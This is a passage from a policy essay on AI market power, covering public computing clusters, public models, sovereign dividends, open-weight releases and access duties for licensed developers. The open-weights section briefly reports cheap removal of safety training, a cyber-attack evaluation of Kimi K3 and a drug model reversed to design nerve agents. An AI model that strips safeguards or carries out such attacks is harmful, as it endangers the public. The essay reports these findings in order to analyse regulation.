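California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, would also set up a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium would report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should run it and which users it should serve. This section of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The Economic Security Project, which supported the law, describes CalCompute more ambitiously, as infrastructure for start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs.

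The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists five items for the responsible agency on 28 May, none of them about CalCompute. Lawmakers could have funded CalCompute elsewhere in the budget, but the consortium must deliver its report before any cluster can be set up, so CalCompute is unlikely to help newcomers soon.

Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that some of the state's public colleges are already building their own data centres and AI products to rival ChatGPT, while continuing to work with commercial providers.

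Europe has gone further. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and by October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories". These combine a supercomputer with training and technical help, and are open to companies as well as universities. Small firms can get time for free, including up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast procedure. Renting that much time would cost about $100,000, so the grant is roughly the same size as NAIRR's but without the focus on academic research.

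The planned "gigafactories" are meant for training the largest models. The European Commission wants up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to help build them. Private investors would cover most of the cost and would expect customers who can pay. A gigafactory could therefore end up serving Europe's largest AI companies unless its contracts reserve computing time for small ones.

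| System | Chips | FLOP per year | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newest chips, January 2026 | 1,360 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 29 years |
| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.4 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 years |
| One EU gigafactory, with H100s | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 months |

All of these figures assume that a machine does nothing else, which no public supercomputer could justify for long.

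### Apertus and the public option

A public model helps people who couldn't train one even with free chips. The best-known example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on the publicly funded Alps supercomputer and published the parameters, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. Anyone may download it, so no official decides who gets access. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecommunications company, runs it for business customers.

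A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about an eightieth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and would cost roughly $9 million in rented H100 time. The model was comparable to Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, so it was more than a year behind the leaders when it came out. But it has strengths that the leaders had less reason to develop. Its training data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and left out websites that had asked AI developers not to use them.

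The closest American equivalent is a project to build open models for science, led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. NSF is contributing $75 million to this public project, and the chipmaker Nvidia is contributing $77 million, slightly more than half the cost.

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued in 2024 that the US government should fund, own and run AI itself, alongside private companies. This "public option" would give agencies and citizens an alternative if private developers raised prices or refused to serve them. It wouldn't necessarily help new developers. A start-up that builds products on a free public model would save money, but one that sells its own model would have to compete with the free one.

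### A CERN for AI

Under other proposals, several countries would jointly fund an international laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members contribute according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, and panels of scientists advise on which experiments get time on the machines. CERN's founding convention prohibits military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

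CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades without letting the biggest contributor run it. But no company wanted to build a particle collider, whereas an AI laboratory modeled on CERN would have to compete with Google and OpenAI for researchers and chips. It would also need to move faster than CERN, whose members approved its current collider 14 years before it started up in 2008. If the laboratory trained a model that could find serious security flaws, it could hardly publish the parameters. Its council would have to choose who could use the model, and would face the same problems of selected access that the United States faced in 2026.

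A CERN for AI would also be expensive. CERN itself spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that an AI version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, or about eight times as much per year. Unlike the merged projects in the previous section, it would leave private developers free to compete, so governments would spend this money with no guarantee of getting the best model.

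### Whether a public model would need a licence

Aguirre's tiers classify AI systems by what they can do, regardless of who owns them. Training Apertus took less computation than his reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Because Apertus is general but neither very autonomous nor very capable, it would need at most a safety case before release. MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. It would let people keep using Apertus but forbid anyone from training another model of that size from scratch, because it limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP.

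The FRONTIER Act could unintentionally exempt a public laboratory with a model near the leading edge from some duties, because the Act's two upper tiers apply only to developers with revenues above $50 million and $5 billion, respectively. A public laboratory that gave its model away would not have that revenue, so it could spend $10 billion without having to hire a licensed inspector. Anthropic's framework would avoid this gap because it would cover developers based on high research spending alone. Public ownership does not make a model safer, so a rule based on capability or spending makes more sense here than one that also requires large revenue.

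A government that owned a leading model and also licensed competing developers would have a conflict of interest, much like a government that owned shares in one developer. It could reduce the conflict by having an independent agency make the licensing decisions and by publishing the public model's results on the same tests used for other models.

### A share of the profits

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human suggests that governments could tax AI companies and put part of the money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The fund would hold shares in the companies and pay dividends to the population. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so Aguirre also mentions a more radical version, a single fund that all humans would own jointly.

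Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable*, models how productive AI would have to become to finance payments to everyone. Let *B* be the total payment as a share of GDP, and Θ the share of AI profits that the public captures through taxes or ownership. With other conditions held constant, the productivity that AI needs on the tasks it automates is proportional to:

(*B* / Θ)^0.66

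A payment worth 11% of GDP would require AI to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation if the public captures about 15% of the profits, roughly the present rate in the model. Capturing 33% lowers the requirement to 3.2 times, and capturing 100% lowers it only to about 1.5 times, before counting any harm that nationalisation might do to the companies. A payment of 5% of GDP would require AI to be 3.3 times as productive at the present rate. The model assumes a simplified economy in which AI creates no new kinds of work, so the figures are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when a dividend could start.

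In the model, dividends and competition can also conflict, because concentration raises the profits available to share and opening the market can reduce them. Nayebi stresses that this is a finding about public revenue, not a reason to want monopolies. But dividends would give voters, as well as the government, a reason to keep newcomers out.

Dividends also don't give the public control of AI companies. Suppose these companies pay out $100 billion a year and a US fund owns 10% of them. Each of 340 million residents would get about $29 a year, but no say in what the companies build or whom they serve. If the fund's shares carry votes, its managers or the government would cast them. Similarly, Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025 but gave them no vote on where companies drill.

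Money can buy access to a model that is on sale, but not to one that a developer or government has reserved for selected users. In spring 2026, for example, a small software company could not have used a dividend to get into Project Glasswing, because only a duty to supply would have given it access.

### Keeping up with the leaders

A supercomputer starts to become outdated as soon as a government buys it. If computing gets 30% cheaper every year, the original price of a five-year-old machine would now buy about six times as much computing power. Private developers have the same problem but replace chips continuously, while a public agency may have to wait for its next budget. Buying a fifth of the machine each year would help, if lawmakers could commit the money in advance.

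Governments can afford a large training run. The administration requested $1.2 billion in its 2027 budget for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to the university newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. If half of that money were spent on B200 chips at $50,000 each, the 12,000 chips could perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is more than it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Public bodies are further behind leading developers in methods and staff than in computing power. A leading developer can offer an engineer several times a civil servant's salary, and it learns from experiments that it never publishes.

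A public body can skip much of the work by adapting another developer's open-weight model. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme based a version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. This approach keeps a public model months instead of years behind the leaders, at a small fraction of the cost. It works only while other developers keep publishing their weights.

Many useful public tools don't need to match the largest models. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. At H100 prices, the final run would cost a few hundred dollars. AlphaFold needed data more than computation, and it learned from a public archive of protein structures that scientists had been filling for 50 years. Governments hold or fund a lot of similar data in hospitals, weather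 services and farm research.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several such projects. Researchers used NAIRR computing time to train a model on a collection of more than 134 million captioned images so that it can identify insects, weeds and plant diseases. A team at UC San Diego is developing a tool that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. These are good candidates for public supply because a clinic needs a plan that is accurate enough, and gains little from a more general model that can also write software. But NSF chose the examples to show the programme at its best, and doesn't report how many clinics or farmers use the results.

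Specialised public tools are less adequate in cybersecurity, where people using a second-best tool are exposed to attackers with a better one. Aguirre also wants AI assistants that are legally required to put their users first. Public or non-profit bodies could offer these assistants, but they would have to be good enough for people to prefer them to the free ones on their phones.

### Suppliers and political control

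Public programmes buy from, and often depend on, the companies whose power they are supposed to offset. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support to the NAIRR pilot and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, according to NSF, while Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to Claude. Donors can also stop contributing, and Dahan and colleagues list the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" in January 2026. Aguirre's example of a non-profit alternative, the browser maker Mozilla, has the same weakness, since most of its income comes from Google, which makes the leading browser.

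Owning the machines removes the dependence on cloud companies, and the CalCompute law requires a platform that is "fully owned and hosted". But the owner still depends on chip suppliers. All the H100-class processors in NAIRR come from Nvidia, and the Alps supercomputer uses Nvidia chips too. A US rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could import. The US government withdrew it that May, but the next version of Apertus could still depend on a US government decision.

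Public buyers could at least support chipmakers other than Nvidia. NAIRR already offers time on 336 Intel processors and on several unusual designs from smaller firms. That is too little to affect Nvidia's position, but it lets researchers adapt their software to other chips before a shortage or price rise forces them to.

Officials could also favour their friends or punish critics when they allocate computing time. NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025 because reviewers from the Department of Government Efficiency thought the grants focused too much on diversity, and Government Executive reports that the cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes. Those were grants, not computing time, but NSF also runs NAIRR. It can also steer the programme without rejecting anyone for political reasons, by changing the focus areas that reviewers use to judge each proposal.

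Companies also have some influence over access. The committee that matches successful NAIRR applicants to machines includes a representative of every provider, so a private supplier could learn what a future competitor is working on. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to stay hidden from the private partners.

Budgets may matter more than individual decisions. The administration proposed cutting NSF's funding by more than half for 2026. Congress instead cut it by 3%, to $8.75 billion, according to the university association AAU. The administration has requested $4.86 billion for 2027. A start-up that relied on public chips would have to plan around this budget dispute every year.

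Congress Docket reports that a Senate bill, S. 4441, would write NAIRR into law. That would make it harder for one administration to close, but Congress could still leave it without money, a risk that CalCompute also faces. Having several funders gives better protection. New York has a $400 million university consortium called Empire AI, and a team that the federal government turned down could apply there if a team member belonged to the consortium. For small requests, an agency could give every qualified applicant a fixed allowance, or draw lots when there were too many, so that officials didn't have to choose among them. That wouldn't work for a training run that needs a whole supercomputer for months, because somebody has to choose one project over hundreds of others.

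## Open weights and duties to share access

Even with public supply, most of the best models will stay in private hands. A government can still stop their owners from deciding alone who may use them. It can let developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run the model without permission, or let them keep the weights but make them sell access on fair terms. A strict licence would probably rule out publishing the weights of the most capable models, so the terms of access would matter more.

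### How open weights weaken gatekeepers

The owner of a closed model can refuse a customer, raise the price or withdraw the model, but customers of an open-weight model can run it themselves or find another host. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computing power. Moonshot published them on 27 July, and Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering the model through one marketplace.

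But most of the providers charged the same price as Moonshot. K3's licence may be part of the reason, because it requires companies with revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit. Companies can run K3 themselves instead, but just holding its 1.56 terabytes of files in memory would take about 20 H100s, which together rent for roughly $350,000 a year.

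Customers who choose an open model also give up some capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking skills in October. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.AI in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to what customers experience.

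Open models are often cheaper than closed ones, but not always. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, which means they earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Brookings attributes this to switching costs, but many customers may think the best model is worth the price.

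### Why a licence may exclude open models

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely much on safeguards in its safety case, because others can remove those safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Meta model for less than $200. Newer defences last longer, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), even the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

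Most users lack the skill to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can remove them and publish the modified model for everyone else. The developer can't recall the original or the modified version, or see who is using them.

The remaining argument is that the model is incapable of serious harm. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, want developers to test the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open models. Under licensing rules like these, an open model could fail even though an equally capable closed one passed.

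Removing hazardous material from the training data makes it easier for developers to argue that a model is incapable. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But a user can still give the model the missing information, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which abilities.

The incapability argument could soon fail for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A regulator could reasonably have called K3 incapable or dangerous, depending on the threshold. In October, Epoch AI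 reported that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, other customers then got online access, and the company published the weights last. A staged release gives defenders some time to prepare, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

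*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models is misdirected, because researchers also removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service. This is a good reason to examine such services before licensing a closed model, but a weaker defence of open weights, since the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data, cancel an account or end the service.

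A regulator could also judge a model by how much danger it adds to what people can already download. If people could do the same harm as cheaply with an earlier open model, the new one adds little. This rule would help newcomers, but an American agency that followed it would approve any ability that a foreign developer had already published. Small increases in danger could also add up over many releases.

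### Whether open models disperse power

The dispute over open weights became heated in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that critics such as David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture.

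In Nvidia's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral argue that open weights increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that the company gains from every new model that needs chips.

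Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities a public good and agreed that they help competition for at least some uses. But he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass the same mandatory tests. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unconvinced and thinks restrictions would only push developers towards non-American tools. Identical tests could also exclude open models in practice if passing required safeguards that nobody could remove.

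The two camps also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted there answered that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Amodei worries most about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but a defence would take years. The case for open weights is therefore stronger in software, where developers can often fix flaws in days, than in biology.

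In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre doubts that open models would disperse power even if they were safe. He compares them to operating systems, where Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate despite open alternatives. Masnick is more hopeful about open software because Linux, a free operating system, became the foundation of the internet.

Each is right about a different market. Linux ran on only about 4% of desktop computers in 2024, but it runs much of the internet. Yet according to Brookings, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, so free software did not spread control of the machines it runs on among more companies. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, expect the same to happen with AI. They cite Amazon, which in 2019 launched its own database service based on the open-source product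 MongoDB. They also argue that a dominant company can use openness to its advantage, as Google did when it gave away Android and attracted developers to its platform.

Open weights therefore help companies that adapt models more than those that want to compete with the big hosts. The supply of open-weight models also depends heavily on China, and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

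### Five duties for a licensed developer

If the law keeps the most capable models closed, a licence can impose duties on developers towards their customers. Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, would adapt rules that the United States developed for railways and telephone companies. They would apply these rules to chips and cloud computing as well as models, and they prefer setting rules in advance to bringing antitrust suits after harm has occurred.

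Suppose a licensed developer sells a tool that designs drug molecules, and also makes drugs. The tool costs $100 million a year to maintain and improve, plus $0.5 million to serve each of its 40 users, one of which is the developer's own drug business. A small biotech company wants to use the tool to treat a disease that the drug business is also working on. If both sell a treatment, each can expect to earn $8 million a year before paying for the tool. If only one does, it can expect $20 million.

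Without a duty to share access, the developer would refuse to serve the biotech company. The most it could charge is $8 million, so serving both would earn it 8 + 8 − 1 = $15 million a year. By refusing, it would earn 20 − 0.5 = $19.5 million.

| Duty | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Equal terms for qualified users | The developer can't refuse the biotech company or charge it more than others | It can set a high price for everyone |
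| Published prices | Customers can see secret discounts and plan their costs | The price level, unless a regulator sets it |
| No favouring of its own products | The drug business gets each new version when customers do | The motive to cheat |
| Separation of businesses | The developer no longer gains when a rival drug company fails | The tool is still a monopoly |
| Compulsory licensing | A second company can sell the tool | The developer's lead on the next version |

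An equal-terms duty would make it more expensive, but not impossible, to exclude the biotech company. If most other customers would pay $10 million, the developer could charge everyone that much. The biotech company would then lose $2 million a year and give up. The developer's own drug business would also pay $10 million, but that money would go to its parent company and so stay within the group.

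American transport and telephone law long required companies to file their prices, known as tariffs, and charge only those prices. In some cases regulators also set the prices. To cover its costs in this example, the developer would need 100/40 + 0.5 = $3 million from each user, which would leave the biotech company with $5 million. If a regulator capped the price at the $0.5 million cost of serving a user, the developer could not pay for the next version. A drawback of publishing prices is that developers selling similar tools can more easily match each other's prices.

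A ban on favouring its own products would cover speed and technical support as well as new versions. It should also stop the drug business from looking at customers' searches, which reveal the diseases they are working on. Such rules are hard to enforce. After a 1996 law made local telephone companies open their networks to competitors, Verizon's predecessor in New York failed to fill competitors' orders properly and had to pay $13 million in penalties and compensation. The biotech company might also be afraid to complain about a supplier it couldn't replace.

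Separation is easier to check, because a company either owns a drug business or doesn't. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they would not favour their own shipments. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which then had to connect customers to every long-distance company on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than 60% in roughly a decade. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that separation could keep developers of general-purpose models out of related AI markets.

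Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a separated company can still choose its customers, and the drug example shows why it might. If the developer sold its drug business, it could charge that business up to $20 million for exclusive use of the tool against the disease, and keep $19.5 million after costs. Selling to both companies would bring in at most $15 million after costs. Separation therefore also needs a duty to offer equal terms. A drawback of separation is that the developer would no longer learn directly from its own drug trials.

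Compulsory licensing would make the developer supply the model itself to another company for a regulated fee. If the second seller paid a fee of $2.5 million for each user and spent another $0.5 million serving that user, competition could bring the price down towards $3 million. The developer would still have the staff and data to build a better version, so the duty would have to cover updates. A second copy of the weights would also give thieves another target.

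AT&T's history suggests that compulsory licensing can increase innovation but may not be enough by itself. In 1956 AT&T agreed to license its existing patents, most of them for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but had no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors out. A company that licensed the drug-design model could face the same problem if it needed computing power or data that only the developer controlled.

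### Deciding who qualifies

A drug-design tool can also design poisons. In 2022, researchers at a small American company reported that they had reversed the goal of their own drug-design model, which then generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. Equal access to such a tool can only mean holding every applicant to the same conditions.

A developer could use those conditions to keep competitors out. AT&T long barred customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its network, saying this protected the system. After the Federal Communications Commission rejected the ban in 1968, AT&T required customers to rent a protective device from it. In the 1970s the commission replaced that requirement with published technical standards, and any device that met them could connect. It is much harder to test whether a user is dangerous than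 whether a telephone is faulty, but a developer still shouldn't decide whether a competitor applying for access is safe.

If eligibility rules were published, the biotech company would know what it needed before it applied. The rules might require a registered business, named users, secure computers and a record of every molecule the tool designs. Anthropic published no such rules for Project Glasswing. Clear rules are easy to apply, but an attacker could learn from them what to fake, and incumbents could lobby for conditions that only they meet, such as five years in the industry.

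Vetting would wrongly refuse many applicants, and independent appeals can correct those mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them intend harm. If vetting catches 90% of those ten and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else, it turns away nine dangerous people and about 200 honest ones. New companies would probably suffer most of the wrong refusals because they have the shortest records. A six-month appeal would cost the 15-person team in the earlier example $1.5 million, so the right to appeal would be of little use to a small company unless decisions were quick. A tribunal could hear sensitive evidence in private so that attackers don't learn how the vetting works.

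Graduated access would reduce the damage from a wrong refusal. *Keep the Future Human* calls for tiers based on risk, and Tse and colleagues suggest several ways of giving approved users more access than the public. The biotech company could start with an online version that blocks molecules resembling known poisons and records every request. After a full check, it could get a version with fewer blocks, and only a few highly secure laboratories would hold the weights. The company could keep working at the lowest level during an appeal, but that level would be useless to it if the blocks also ruled out the drugs it wanted to design, such as a highly toxic cancer drug.

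These measures work best together. Published rules would probably help small companies most, as with government approval of releases, but graduated access matters more where a mistaken approval could lead to many deaths.

Either the customer or the developer has to pay for the vetting. If a thorough check costs $30,000, it adds only 1% to the bill of a company that pays $3 million a year for the tool. A university group that wants $20,000 worth of use would pay more for the check than for the tool. If the developer pays instead, it loses money on every small customer and has a reason to find fault with their applications. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that licensing users could itself raise barriers to entry.

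Spreading the cost of checks over all customers would solve much of the problem. Checking 200 small users would cost $6 million, or 5% of the $120 million that the 40 large users pay at the regulated price. A public body could reduce the cost further by issuing a credential that every licensed developer had to accept. A user of five tools would then need one $30,000 check instead of five. There is a precedent in biology, where the FBI checks people before American laboratories may let them handle the most dangerous pathogens.

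### Whether access duties would entrench the developer

Duties to share access might protect the monopoly they are supposed to control. If every drug company can use the leading tool at a fair price, few will pay to develop another, and the tool becomes the industry standard. The regulator may then see its job as keeping the tool running.

The drug example supports this objection. A second developer with the same costs that won half of the 40 users would have to charge 100/20 + 0.5 = $5.5 million to cover its costs. It could undercut a monopolist charging $8 million, but not one whose regulated price is $3 million. The low price helps drug companies today, but it removes the reason to build a competing tool.

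Something similar may have happened with American telephones. In 1907 independent companies had about half the country's telephones. In 1913 AT&T promised to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, which made building a competing network less useful. By the 1930s AT&T had about four-fifths of all telephones. Officials had also allowed it to buy many independent companies, so the promise was only part of the cause.

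A regulator could leave room for competitors by setting a higher price. At $6 million, the biotech company would still earn $2 million a year, and a second tool that won half the market could cover its costs. The regulator could also end the duties once the developer's market share fell below a set level. Both measures would make customers pay more in the short term for a chance of competition later, so they make sense only if somebody is likely to build a second tool.

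Rules that make it easier to switch developers would lower customers' costs. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a common interface, so that software written for one developer's model could work with another's. They compare this to rules that let people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. In the drug example, customers should also be able to take their design records with them. The standard would then be the interface, which anyone could use, instead of one company's tool.

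Drug companies could also build a shared tool without giving each other their data. In federated learning, each participant trains a common model on its own machines and shares only the resulting changes. Ten large drug companies tested this method in a European project called MELLODDY between 2019 and 2022. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that a law could require competitors to use federated learning. Companies that owned the tool together would have less reason to overcharge its users, since they would be those users, but they might still want to keep out a new drug company.

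A model can become the standard even without access duties. Brookings says hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered how they connected to one of its older models. If the drug-design tool is likely to dominate anyway, access duties at least limit what its owner can charge and whom it can refuse. The duties are harder to justify when customers can already switch to other good tools.

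Duties to share access also need a regulator that cares about competition as well as safety. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a single expert agency for both. Such an agency could notice when a safety rule keeps out small users, but it might hesitate to suspend a dangerous tool if every drug company depended on it. A second licensed supplier would therefore help with safety as well as price, because the agency could take one tool off the market while drug companies kept using the other.
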